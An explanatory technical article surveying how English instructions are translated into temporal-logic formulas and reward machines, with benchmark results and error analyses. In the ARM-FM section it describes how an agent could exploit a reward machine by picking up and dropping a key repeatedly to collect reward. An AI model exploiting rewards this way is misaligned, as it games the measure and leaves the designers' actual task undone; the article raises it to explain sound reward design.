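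The strictest remedy is to block unsafe actions before the agent takes them. In GeoGrid, a filter could remove every move that leads onto a triangle, both during and after training. This is the only one of the three remedies that enforces "always" as a rule instead of penalizing violations. The filter needs a model of where each action can lead. On the slippery floor, it would have to block every move with any chance of sliding onto a triangle, which might leave the agent no way to reach green.

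## How is an English instruction turned into a formula or a reward machine?

Compiling a reward machine starts from a formula, which few people can write. A program that translates an English instruction into a formula has to work out which propositions the instruction's phrases refer to and which temporal operators connect those propositions. Lang2LTL (Liu et al., 2023) does these two steps separately.

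### One command, step by step

A drone in a city receives the command "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank." It has a database of landmarks. Each entry contains an identifier such as *walmart* or *chase*, a description from a map (name, address, kind of business) and a function that returns true when the drone is near the landmark. Together these functions make up the labelling function. Lang2LTL then works through five steps:

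1. **Find the referring phrases.** GPT-4, prompted with a few examples, picks out "the store on Main Street" and "the bank". It has to take the first phrase whole, although "store" and "Main Street" are each names of something.
2. **Match each phrase to a landmark.** A language model converts the phrase and every description in the database into vectors, called embeddings, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. For a phrase vector a and a description vector b, the similarity is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), the cosine of the angle between them. The system picks the landmark with the highest value, here *walmart* for the store and *chase* for the bank.
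3. **Replace the phrases by placeholders.** The sentence becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B."
4. **Translate what remains.** A second model outputs F A ∧ (¬A U B).
5. **Put the landmarks back.** The result is F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase).

The second half of the formula keeps the drone away from the store until it has reached the bank. The simpler F(B ∧ F A) would be wrong because a drone that visited the store, then the bank, then the store again would satisfy it.

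The matching step always returns a landmark, even if it is a poor match. If the database contains no bank, the drone will go to the landmark with the most similar description, and the formula will look normal.

### Why replace the phrases at all?

Steps 1 and 2 are phrase grounding, and step 3 is lifting. The lifted formula has the same structure as F b ∧ (¬b U r), the formula for "go to blue at some point, but not before red". Because lifting removes the names, a model that has learned to translate one of these commands can also translate the other.

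Hsiung, Mehta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* that earlier translators lacked this ability. These sequence-to-sequence networks read a sentence word by word and write a formula symbol by symbol, choosing each symbol from a fixed list, so they cannot write a proposition for an object that is missing from the list. A variant called CopyNet can also copy words from the sentence, which is enough for "go to CVS and then go to the park" but not for "make sure the light is on before putting the ball in the small bucket", because that formula needs a proposition like *ball_in_small_bucket*, which isn't a word in the sentence. The number of such combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects and attributes.

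Hsiung and colleagues' network instead outputs something like a function call, with the name of a task and the objects it applies to. The system derives a template formula for each task name from a single example, then fills in the objects.

Lifting also lets researchers generate more training data from the same commands. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 commands with their formulas and then permuted the placeholders, so that a sentence about A and B also appeared as one about C and A. This gave them 49,655 sentences and 2,125 different formulas.

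But some meaning can get lost when placeholders replace phrases. In "pick up the apple and then bring it to me", an example from *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), the system has to link "it" to the apple. Lang2LTL handles only noun phrases and proper names, not pronouns. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) gives a sample translation of "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as F(red_room ∧ F green_room), which omits the box. The formula is right only if the labelling function makes *green_room* true when the box, not just the robot, is in the green room.

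### Getting by with fewer formulas

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) divides these translators into three generations. The first used classifiers that recognised a fixed set of patterns in a sentence, the second fine-tuned language models on pairs of sentences and formulas, and the third relies on large language models. The sequence-to-sequence network of Gopalan and colleagues also learned from sentence-formula pairs. These pairs take a lot of work to produce, because somebody who knows the logic has to write or check every formula, and much of the later research aims to avoid this work.

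In *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*, Wang, Ross and colleagues (2020) trained a parser without any formulas in the training data. They paired each sentence with three recordings of a robot carrying it out in different environments. The parser proposes a formula for the sentence and gets a reward of 0 if any of the recordings violates it. Otherwise the reward is the average probability that a planner that can already carry out formulas would have taken the recorded actions when given this one.

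The first rule eliminates formulas that are too strict, and the second discourages ones that are too loose. Suppose the sentence is "go to the tree, then the house" and the parser proposes only "eventually be at the house". All three recordings satisfy this formula, but a planner whose only goal is to reach the house would rarely go via the tree, so the recorded actions have a low probability. Another network is trained to reconstruct the original sentence from the parser's internal representation, which discourages the parser from ignoring parts of the sentence. Wang and colleagues left negation out of their target logic, so their parser cannot express a ban such as G ¬t.

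Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, built their pairs of English sentences and formulas by starting from the formulas, because translating a formula into stilted English is much easier than the reverse. They generated formulas, converted them to English with rules or a few expert-written templates, and had GPT-3 rephrase each sentence in ten ways. They needed at most twelve human annotations per dataset.

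Chen and colleagues did something similar with lifted text. A program generated random formulas, GPT-3 described them in English, and human annotators corrected the descriptions. Many of the formulas made no sense to people, so the researchers had GPT-3 translate its own descriptions back into formulas. This tended to replace the strange formulas with more natural ones, and the annotators' speed rose from about 80 pairs an hour to about 120. The researchers then fine-tuned T5, a fairly small language model, on about 28,000 pairs, including some from older datasets. When the system translates a new instruction, GPT-3 replaces the phrases that express propositions with placeholders, T5 translates the lifted sentence, and a program puts the propositions back.

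The notation can also affect how well a language model translates instructions into formulas. Liu and colleagues write each operator before its arguments, as in ∧ F A U ¬ A B, which needs no brackets. Chen and colleagues found that T5 did much better with the usual order and with words for the operators, as in "globally ((prop_1 or prop_2) imply prop_3)", probably because this looks more like English.

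*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) involved no training. It prompts a general-purpose model with two worked examples and has it explain its translation phrase by phrase before giving the formula. For the requirement that every request (p) is eventually followed by a grant (q), the model should list "every" as G, "eventually" as F and "followed by" as →, and then combine them into G(p → F q). The tool queries the model several times, displays the most common answer and uses the level of agreement as a confidence score.

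Users can also correct the model by editing the list of phrases instead of rewriting a formula. For example, "go to red or blue and then green" could mean F r ∨ F(b ∧ F g), in which red alone is enough, or F((r ∨ b) ∧ F g), in which green is always required. A user who wants the second can add the entry "red or blue" = r ∨ b, and the tool includes it in the next prompt.

### Training a translator against a checker

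A language model can write a formula that isn't valid LTL, or one that no trace can satisfy. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) checks for both and uses the results to train the translator. The system takes a requirement and a definition of each proposition, and translates the requirement in stages.

The first stage does not write LTL. A language model writes an intermediate language in which each operator has a fixed English keyword, such as "always" for G, "eventually" for F and "until" for U. The running example, with its red, blue and green objects and its ban on triangles, becomes

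eventually, (r and eventually, (b and eventually, g)) and always, not t.

An ordinary parser then converts this to LTL by fixed rules, so any mistake in meaning must come from the language model. Without brackets, F(r ∧ F(b ∧ F g)) and F r ∧ F b ∧ F g would become the same text, and the order of the colours would be lost. The keyword rules printed in the paper leave the brackets out, but the working version evidently has them, because the system's repair tool can insert and delete them.

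*Grammar-constrained decoding* gives zero probability to any next word the grammar doesn't allow as the model writes. After parsing, a software library called Spot converts the formula to an automaton and checks whether it is unsatisfiable or trivial. An unsatisfiable formula, such as F t ∧ G ¬t, is false on every trace, while a trivial one, such as t ∨ ¬t, is true on every trace and so requires nothing. If a formula fails either check or doesn't parse, the repair tool tries small edits, first with simple rules and then with a neural network that edits the syntax tree. The system rejects any formula it can't repair.

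The model first learns from more than 200,000 pairs of requirements and translations. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the "agent" is the translator itself and each output s earns

R(s) = α · [s parses] + β · [the formula is satisfiable and not trivial] − γ · (number of repairs).

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. α, β and γ are weights (γ is not a discount factor here). The model generates several candidates for each requirement, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

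This reward does not depend on whether the formula means the same as the sentence. In the running example, a translator would get the full reward for "always, not r", which forbids the agent from visiting red. The translator has to learn meaning from the earlier training on pairs. However, Quansah and Bonnah report that translations matched the reference less often without the reinforcement learning stage, so that stage seems to help with meaning indirectly.

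### Choosing symbols instead of writing text

Invalid formulas are a problem only for a model that writes free text. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) return to classifiers in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, with a version that can also handle nested formulas. They want the translator to run on a robot's own hardware, and their model has only about 421 million parameters.

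One version answers a fixed catalogue of questions about the instruction all at once, such as which places, if any, the robot should visit, in what order, and which it should avoid. For the running example, the answers would be "red, blue, green" and "triangles". A program inserts each answer into the template for its pattern and joins the results with ∧, which gives F(r ∧ F(b ∧ F g)) ∧ G ¬t. This works as long as the catalogue contains every pattern users need and their instructions are simple combinations of those patterns.

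For anything more deeply nested, a second version builds the formula from the outside in. At every open position it chooses an operator or a proposition, and each operator opens new positions for its arguments. For the running example, the choices at successive levels would be:

| Level | Symbols chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | ∧ |
| 2 | F, G |
| 3 | ∧, ¬ |
| 4 | r, F, t |
| 5 | ∧ |
| 6 | b, F |
| 7 | g |

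The model runs once per level, so it needs seven runs for these twelve symbols, while a text generator needs one run per token. Only propositions are available at the last permitted level, so the process always ends with a valid formula. However, a wrong choice near the top affects everything below it. If the model chose ∨ at level 1, the formula could still allow the agent to skip the errand even if every other symbol were right.

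### Writing the reward machine directly

A language model can also write a reward machine directly, without first producing a formula. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one model writes the machine from a description of the task and an image of the environment, and another criticises it. The critic checks whether the machine enforces the right order, covers every relevant change, penalises lost progress and avoids rewards that an agent could exploit. The first model revises the machine over several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any round.

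One of the tasks is to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. After three rounds, the models had produced this machine:

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | agent has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | agent is at the goal | u₃ | 1.0 |
| any | anything else | no change | 0 |

The generator also writes a short Python function to detect each event, and a critic reviews these functions too. The function for the first event returns true if the agent is carrying a key. Finally, the generator writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent's policy receives an embedding of this text instead of a state number, so what it learns about fetching a blue key can help it fetch a red one.

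Without the penalty for losing the key, an agent could keep picking up the key and dropping it forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, this would earn about 10, while finishing the task earns at most 2.5, including the environment's own reward of 1. Models don't always get such details right. In a similar task, the generated machine had no transition for dropping the key until a person pointed this out. In a third task, a person asked for more intermediate rewards. In the robot-arm tasks, the rewards led the arm to grasp an object but never move it to its destination, so a person rescaled them.

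In a Minecraft-like task, where the agent has to collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond, no person intervened. The reward machine printed in the paper assigns the reward for stone to a transition from u₀ to u₁, but stone takes the machine from u₁ to u₂. The rewards for iron and the diamond have the same error. The agents did learn the whole sequence, so the error may be only in the printed version. A simple program could have found it by comparing the list of rewards with the list of transitions.

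Parac, Ardon and colleagues instead have a language model first write one set of propositions for all the tasks in an environment. The model then splits each task into independent sub-tasks and writes a small machine for each, and the system combines these machines into one. The model also receives a description of the environment's physical constraints, so it can include conditions that the instruction doesn't mention, such as needing to unlock a drawer before opening it.

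### Formula or machine?

A formula is usually shorter than the equivalent reward machine. "Visit all six objects in any order" takes six "eventually" clauses as a formula but 64 states as a reward machine, so a model that writes the whole machine at once has many more chances to make a mistake. Splitting the task, as Parac, Ardon and colleagues do, removes much of this disadvantage, because six two-state machines are easy to write and a program can combine them.

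Formulas are also easier to compare. Spot tests whether φ₁ and φ₂ are semantically equivalent by checking that no trace satisfies φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or ¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Researchers can therefore test a translation exactly if they have a correct formula to compare it with. A similar test can show whether two machines accept the same traces, but not whether 0.2 is a sensible reward for picking up a key. Creus Castanver and colleagues used another language model to judge the machines that their generators wrote.

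In return, a machine shows each step and its reward, and the machine's author can choose any rewards. It can also include knowledge missing from the instruction. A direct translation of the key task would be F(k ∧ F(d ∧ F g)), where k means that the agent has the key, d that the door is open and g that the agent is at the goal. This formula only requires the agent to have held the key at some point, so a machine compiled from it would stay in u₁ if the agent dropped the key. The ARM-FM machine goes back to u₀, which is more helpful to an agent that still has to unlock the door.

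This mixes what the speaker wants with the model's plan for achieving it. If the speaker only cares about reaching the green square and the door is already open, the ARM-FM machine still gives no reward until the agent has fetched the key. It has the same weakness as the bridge-building machine that allowed only one recipe.

### Revising the automaton after a contradiction

An agent may discover during training that the automaton is wrong. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the language model's automaton as a guess in LARL-RM, their method from *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a self-driving car has to turn right at a junction. They ask GPT-3.5 to answer as an expert on American traffic rules, express each step of its answer in terms of given propositions (green light, car, pedestrian), and derive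 states and transitions from these steps.

The automaton does not pay the reward. It only indicates which traces might earn one, and so narrows the search for a reward machine:

1. A solver looks for the smallest reward machine that fits all stored traces and gives positive rewards only to traces that the automaton accepts.
2. The agent trains with this machine and compares the predicted rewards with those it actually receives.
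3. If they differ, the algorithm stores the trace and searches for a new machine.
4. If a trace earned a reward but the automaton rejects it, the automaton must be wrong. The algorithm adds the trace to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton.

After a fixed number of such requests, the algorithm ignores the automaton and learns from the traces alone, so a bad guess can slow the agent down but not mislead it permanently.

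Only an automaton that is too strict can cause the contradiction in step 4. Suppose that, in the running example, the language model wrongly puts blue before red. When the agent earns a reward for red, then blue, then green, the automaton rejects the trace and the algorithm requests a new automaton. If the language model instead omits the ban on triangles, the automaton accepts every rewarded trace, so no contradiction arises. The agent can still learn the ban in step 3, from episodes in which it touched a triangle and didn't get the reward that its machine predicted.

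LARL-RM therefore needs an environment that already gives the correct reward. If the English instruction is the only source of the reward, the agent receives whatever reward the generated machine outputs, so the agent's experience cannot show that the machine is wrong.

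## How often is the translation wrong, and why?

In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured the translator NL2TL's accuracy at 100% in one test and 46% in another. Quansah and Bonnah measured 6.8% for the same system. Lang2LTL translated 82% of commands correctly in the test that Liu and colleagues designed for it, but only 2.1% in Quansah and Bonnah's. Most of this spread comes from differences in what the tests count as a correct formula, whether the translator also has to do the phrase grounding, and how new and complicated the formulas are.

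### What counts as a correct formula?

The simplest test compares the output with a reference formula symbol by symbol. It rejects correct answers that are written differently, such as ¬F t when the reference is the equivalent G ¬t. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models translate 15 requirements from software documents, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% of its formulas correct. But when they compared its five formulas for each requirement in pairs, only 37% of the pairs had the same structure, so a comparison with a single reference string would have rejected many of its correct answers.

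Semantic equivalence avoids this problem, and most recent tests use it. It can still reject a formula that is right for practical purposes. Suppose a translator renders the running example (red, then blue, then green, and never a triangle) as

F(r ∧ X F(b ∧ X F g)) ∧ G ¬t.

The two added X's require the three visits to happen at different steps. No object in GeoGrid has two colours, so this formula gives the same result as the reference on every path the agent could take. An equivalence checker still counts it as wrong, because the two formulas differ on a trace where r, b and g are all true at once.

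Names cause a similar problem, because a formula about *at_red* is not equivalent to one about *r*, even if both names mean the same thing. Partly for this reason, *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) does not use an equivalence checker. The paper deals with a related logic about what groups of agents can achieve. It counts a formula as correct if it matches the reference exactly or if a language model judges that it has the same meaning. The judge is the model whose verdicts agreed most closely with people's, and it was not one of the models tested.

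English and colleagues also use a more lenient test with only two traces per sentence, one that should satisfy the formula and one that should violate it. For the running example, the traces could be path A, which obeys the instruction, and path C, which crosses a blue triangle. The formula F(r ∧ F g) ∧ G ¬t omits blue but still passes this test, because path A satisfies it and path C violates it.

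### Lifted or grounded text?

English and colleagues built the VLTL-Bench benchmark around three imaginary settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. They tested each stage of translation separately, giving it the correct output of the previous stage, and then tested all the stages together.

In one warehouse sentence, a robot must at every moment drop off "the long chair" at the loading dock, wait, or look for "the glass for alcoholic beverage". With placeholders for the phrases, the sentence translates to G(A ∨ B ∨ C). Phrase grounding is harder because the system has to work out that the warehouse's names for the three activities are *deliver(bench, loading_dock)*, *idle* and *search(wine_glass)*. The table gives NL2TL's accuracy and the best phrase grounding that English and colleagues obtained in each setting. A "dictionary" lists every phrase in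 a sentence with its proposition.

| Accuracy (%) | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL, lifted text | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Phrase grounding, single phrases | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
| Phrase grounding, whole dictionaries | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| NL2TL, end to end | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |

NL2TL, which used T5-base (2019) for the temporal structure, scored between 94.9% and 99.9% on lifted text from four older datasets. For phrase grounding, English and colleagues tried GPT-3.5-turbo (2023), GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025). The last two are small, cheap models, so the largest current models may well match phrases more accurately. Adding a list of everything in the setting to the prompt didn't reliably help. With GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy on single phrases rose from 23.8% to 34.4% in the warehouse but fell from 67.4% to 27.9% for the traffic lights.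 The prompt with the list also had three worked examples instead of nine, which may explain some of the drop.

In the warehouse column, 46.2% of the translations are counted as correct but at most 13.0% of the dictionaries are, even though a formula with a wrong proposition can hardly be equivalent to the reference. The end-to-end figures probably come from the lenient two-trace test, since they match its results almost exactly. By strict equivalence, NL2TL would probably have scored below 13% in the warehouse.

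### How errors multiply

A dictionary is correct only if every phrase in it is right. If each phrase is right with probability p and the errors are independent, all k phrases in a sentence are right with probability pᵏ. For two phrases, this gives 0.823² ≈ 0.68 in the search-and-rescue setting and 0.344² ≈ 0.12 in the warehouse, close to the measured 68.6% and 13.0%.

The running example has four phrases to match: "red object", "blue object", "green object" and "triangles". Suppose that a system matches each phrase correctly 95% of the time and gets the lifted formula right 90% of the time. Then

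- all four phrases are right with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81;
- the whole translation is right with probability 0.81 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73.

More than a quarter of the translations are wrong, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time. A perfect formula stage would raise the share of correct translations to 81%, while cutting the error per phrase from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 86%. In practice, somewhat fewer translations may be wrong, because several errors can fall on the same difficult sentence and produce only one wrong translation.

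Phrase grounding is not always the weak stage. Liu and colleagues found that Lang2LTL picked out the right phrases 98.0% of the time and matched them to the right landmarks 98.2% of the time. Their test phrases were easier, because GPT-4 had written them, such as "Chinese cafe on South King Street", from the same map entries that the system later searched. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o found 98.5% of the propositions in 112 requirements for aerospace systems, but only 49 of its formulas (44%) were correct. It made mistakes mainly where the timing was implicit or was stated far from the events it applied to.

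### Few templates or many?

A benchmark can contain thousands of sentences but only a few kinds of formula. VLTL-Bench has 43 templates, most from the nl2spec benchmark. A model trained on sentences from the same templates can succeed by recognising which template a new sentence fits.

Liu and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by holding back some wordings, some formulas or whole types of formula from the training data. All six translation models they tested were most accurate on new wordings, less accurate on new formulas and least accurate on new types. Accuracy fell most for the fine-tuned models. Only GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were prompted rather than fine-tuned, had any real success with new types, and then mostly with short formulas or ones that shared parts with familiar types. Lang2LTL's 82% score in 21 unseen cities was for new landmarks but familiar types of formula. Without further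 training, it scored 49% on one dataset collected by other researchers and 78% on another, from Gopalan and colleagues. Their own network scored 95.5% after training on that dataset.

A robot demonstration shows how narrow the learned patterns can be. Lang2LTL correctly translated "go to wooden bookshelf at least five times" but failed on "visit counter at least six times". A rival method, in which a language model writes a Python program, handled the second command because a loop works the same way for six repetitions as for five.

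General-purpose models have the opposite problem: they have to work without knowing a benchmark's habits. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, retested the VLTL-Bench templates with recent models. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% right and GPT-5.5 got 74%, although the far smaller and older T5-base had scored 100% on lifted sentences from the same templates. (The percentages correspond to 29 and 31 formulas out of 42, so the two models are only two formulas apart.)

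Unstated conventions may explain part of the gap. One VLTL-Bench sentence has the form "if A, and B next, then C in the step after that". Its reference formula begins with G, so the rule applies at every step, but nothing in the sentence indicates this. Bayat and colleagues follow a different convention in one example, included in some of their prompts, that translates a sentence of the form "if A, then from that point on always B" as A → G B. This formula requires B only if A is true at the first step. A fine-tuned model can learn which convention a benchmark follows, while other models may apply the wrong one.

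### Simple or deep formulas?

Bayat and colleagues also built a benchmark with far more variety. They used Spot, an automaton library, to generate random formulas and discarded any that were unsatisfiable, trivial or equivalent to an earlier one. This left 897 base formulas, and for 578 of them they added an equivalent formula written differently. They used fixed rules to translate all 1,475 into stilted English, then had three language models paraphrase each translation, giving 5,900 sentence-formula pairs in total.

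The running example's formula has 12 symbols, four propositions and temporal operators nested up to three deep. The largest formulas in this benchmark have 80 symbols, ten propositions and nine levels of nesting. All the sentences are lifted, so the models don't have to ground any phrases. A translation counts as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the reference.

| Accuracy (%) | No examples | With examples |
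|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5 | 46.7 |

Bayat and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model to estimate how each kind of complexity relates to correct translation when the others are held fixed. The size of the formula's Büchi automaton (its states plus its transitions) had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in size multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44, which would lower a 68% chance to 48%. The same increase in the length of the formula, measured in its shortest equivalent form in the benchmark, would lower that 68% chance to 58%, and in nesting depth to 62%. The length of the English sentence mattered much less, and its effect was statistically significant for only one of the five models. An instruction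 is hard to translate mainly because of how much an automaton has to keep track of, which can be a lot even when the sentence is short.

Many of the test sentences were faulty. Bayat and colleagues inspected every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly and rewrote those that needed it, which came to 29.3% of all the paraphrases. This raised average accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without examples and 10.7 with them. So many apparent translation errors came from English sentences that no longer expressed the formula clearly. Some faulty paraphrases probably remain, because the team didn't inspect a sentence if even one model had matched its formula. The rewriting may also have made some difficult but accurate sentences easier.

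Accuracy was lower again when the sentences described robot tasks. Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions, such as "the robot is in the blue region", and had GPT-5.4-mini turn the results into natural instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of these correctly. Bayat and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra work of phrase grounding, but the rewriting may have contributed. For example, their rewriting prompt includes an instruction that a robot in the green region must always stay in the yellow one. Under their convention, the underlying formula applies only if the robot starts in the green region. Someone who heard the instruction would probably apply it whenever the robot entered the green region, and a model that did the same would be marked wrong.

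### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Quansah and Bonnah's own system, NeuroNL2LTL, matched the meaning of the reference for only 27.8% of requirements, although 86.2% of its outputs passed every formal check. The paper's error breakdown implies a pass rate of about 79.5% instead. At either pass rate, more than half of the outputs were valid formulas with the wrong meaning.

Their test is one of the hardest. Its requirements come from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices, and its formulas have up to 22 levels when drawn as a tree. The translator has to choose the right propositions from a list supplied with each requirement. The general-purpose models tested all date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 15.4% with five examples, GPT-4o 14.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12.9%. They often used names that didn't match the list, or invented propositions. NL2TL and Lang2LTL did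 worse still, but they were designed for much simpler commands.

Removing the definitions of the propositions lowered NeuroNL2LTL's accuracy from 27.8% to 19.3%. Removing the reinforcement learning stage that rewards valid formulas lowered it to 18.2%.

*LTLGuard* (2026) reports the same gap between valid and correct formulas. Grammar constraints and relevant examples in the prompt raised the share of Mistral-7B's formulas that were valid from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share that were correct rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

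### What the mistakes look like

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed all the checks and sorted them by type. The examples in this table apply their categories to GeoGrid:

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | 41% | F(r ∧ F b ∧ F g) allows green before blue |
| Wrong temporal operator | 28% | ¬b W r instead of ¬b U r |
| Wrong, missing or invented proposition | 17% | F(r ∧ F g) leaves out blue |
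| Failure to use the given definitions | 9% | G ¬c bans circles instead of triangles |
| Other | 5% | |

The operator W, "weak until", is like U except that its right-hand side never has to come true. Under ¬b U r the agent must eventually reach red, but under ¬b W r it can avoid both colours for ever.

Scope errors are the most common kind, which fits the finding that nested formulas are harder. They are also difficult to spot. The first example in the table differs from the correct formula only in its brackets.

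Newcomb and Ochoa used requirements that real organisations had written and got much better results than Quansah and Bonnah. On the first attempt, the six models translated between 63% (GPT 5-mini) and 83% (GPT 5.2) of the requirements correctly. When each model had five attempts, at least one was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but someone would still have to identify it. The test was small, and the checking was more lenient than an equivalence test. The models chose their own propositions, and the researchers used their reference formulas as a guide and accepted other reasonable readings of a requirement.

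The models mistranslated one requirement in 83% of attempts. It allows people to override an automatic mode manually except under certain conditions. A typical translation was "if the automatic mode is on and none of these conditions holds, then an override is permitted". This formula never prohibits an override, although it sounds right. When one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether or not an override is permitted. The models had reversed the implication. To express the exception, the formula must be "if an override is permitted, then none of the conditions holds".

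For a robot, the same mistake could be serious. The correct translation of "You may enter the kitchen, but not while the floor is wet" is G(k → ¬w), where k means the robot is in the kitchen and w means the floor is wet. The reversed version, G(¬w → k), requires the robot to be in the kitchen whenever the floor is dry and allows it to be there when the floor is wet. A reward machine compiled from this formula would train the robot to do almost the opposite of what the speaker wanted.

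Under another difficult requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Just 27% of the translations were correct, because many covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. Such omissions were the most common error in the study, with 32 cases. Badly formed propositions, such as ones that combined several conditions, were second (29), followed by formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement (23). Only two formulas had the wrong syntax.

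The researchers' difficulty ratings did not predict these failures well. They rated the override requirement as medium, but a requirement they rated as hard, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, was translated correctly in all 30 attempts. The retry requirement's wording closely follows the structure of an "until" formula, whereas a permission with an exception has to be rearranged first.

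### Short instructions for robots

Instructions for robots in reinforcement learning experiments are usually shorter and more explicit than engineering requirements, and models translate them much more reliably. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B, an open model from 2026, ten times on each of twelve instructions, including the running example. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine accepted the same sequences of events as an expert's machine, at least for sequences of up to 15 steps. The other six machines were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as having two transitions apply at once. When the model received the expert's propositions instead of writing its own, all 120 machines were right.

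These results depend on splitting each instruction into sub-tasks and combining the small machines. When the model had to write the whole machine at once from the expert's propositions, it succeeded in only 87 of 120 runs. It failed in all 30 runs on three robot-arm tasks whose steps can come in more than one order, such as opening both a drawer and a window. On the GeoGrid instructions it succeeded every time, even on the one that requires visiting all six objects in a partly fixed order.

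Twelve instructions are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and none contains the permissions and exceptions that caused trouble in the engineering requirements. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also trained their agents with the expert's machines, so translation errors did not affect the agents' success rates.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested many more tasks but with a weaker check. They had open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families write reward machines and their accompanying code for 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world with varied goals and rules. Larger models were clearly more reliable. Some models were better at one part than the other. Mistral-Small, for example, wrote correct machines more often than correct code. The judge was another language model, Qwen3-30B, which had no expert-written machines for comparison. Such a judge can miss the same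 reversed conditions and misplaced brackets that the generating models produce. Qwen3-30B also comes from the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest models in the test.

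## How can a wrong translation be caught before training?

An agent that learns from a wrong formula can still earn full reward, so its training results may look normal. Checking the formula before training is safer. But a check has to compare the formula with what the speaker meant, and the instruction's wording doesn't always make that clear.

### One sentence, several formulas

"Go to red, then blue" has at least three reasonable translations:

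| Reading | Formula | Blue, red, blue | Red, nothing, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue at some point after red | F(r ∧ F b) | satisfies | satisfies |
| The same, with no blue before red | F(r ∧ F b) ∧ (¬b U r) | violates | satisfies |
| Blue on the very next step | F(r ∧ X b) | satisfies | violates |

The last two columns are short traces. In one, the agent is on blue, then red, then blue again. In the other, it is on red, then an empty cell, then blue. Each formula gives a different pair of results, so a user who judges both traces can choose between the formulas without reading them.

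Other common words are just as loose:

- "Wait in the hall until the bell rings" leaves open whether the bell has to ring and whether the robot has to leave when it does. The operator U requires the bell to ring but allows the robot to stay.
- "Close the door after you come in" could apply once, F(e ∧ F d), or every time, G(e → F d), where e means that the robot comes in and d that it closes the door.
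- "Avoid" usually translates as G ¬, but English and colleagues deliberately made it an action in one of their benchmark's settings. There, a robot has to "stay away from the active gas leak" at one particular step. Many people would expect it to stay away from then on.

Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate, and at least 9 of the 36 they received were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), so b could come immediately or one step later. The researchers' tool, nl2spec, produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. Another reader might expect b at both of the next two steps.

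Some apparent ambiguities don't affect the meaning, and a program could detect them by checking whether the possible formulas are equivalent, without asking the user. For example, Cosler and colleagues say a person must decide where the brackets go in "a holds until b holds or always a holds", but the two readings, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), are equivalent.

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that keeps several possible translations instead of choosing one. Signal temporal logic (STL) resembles LTL but applies to measured quantities such as speed and has time limits on its operators. The method finds several plausible grammatical analyses of a sentence, converts them to formulas, merges duplicates and gives each remaining formula a plausibility score. This handles ambiguous grammar, but in "go to red, then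 blue" the grammar is clear and the word "then" is ambiguous. A parser would find that ambiguity only if its dictionary listed several meanings for "then".

### Checks that need no user

The cheapest checks need only the formula. NeuroNL2LTL uses two of them: a parser, and Spot's test for unsatisfiable or trivial formulas.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, a series of surveys about how people understand LTL, give an example that gets past a parser. Their students used a language that writes X as "after" and inserts "and" wherever two terms stand side by side. To express that a red light, whenever it is on, goes off at the next step and on again at the one after, a student wrote:

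always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)

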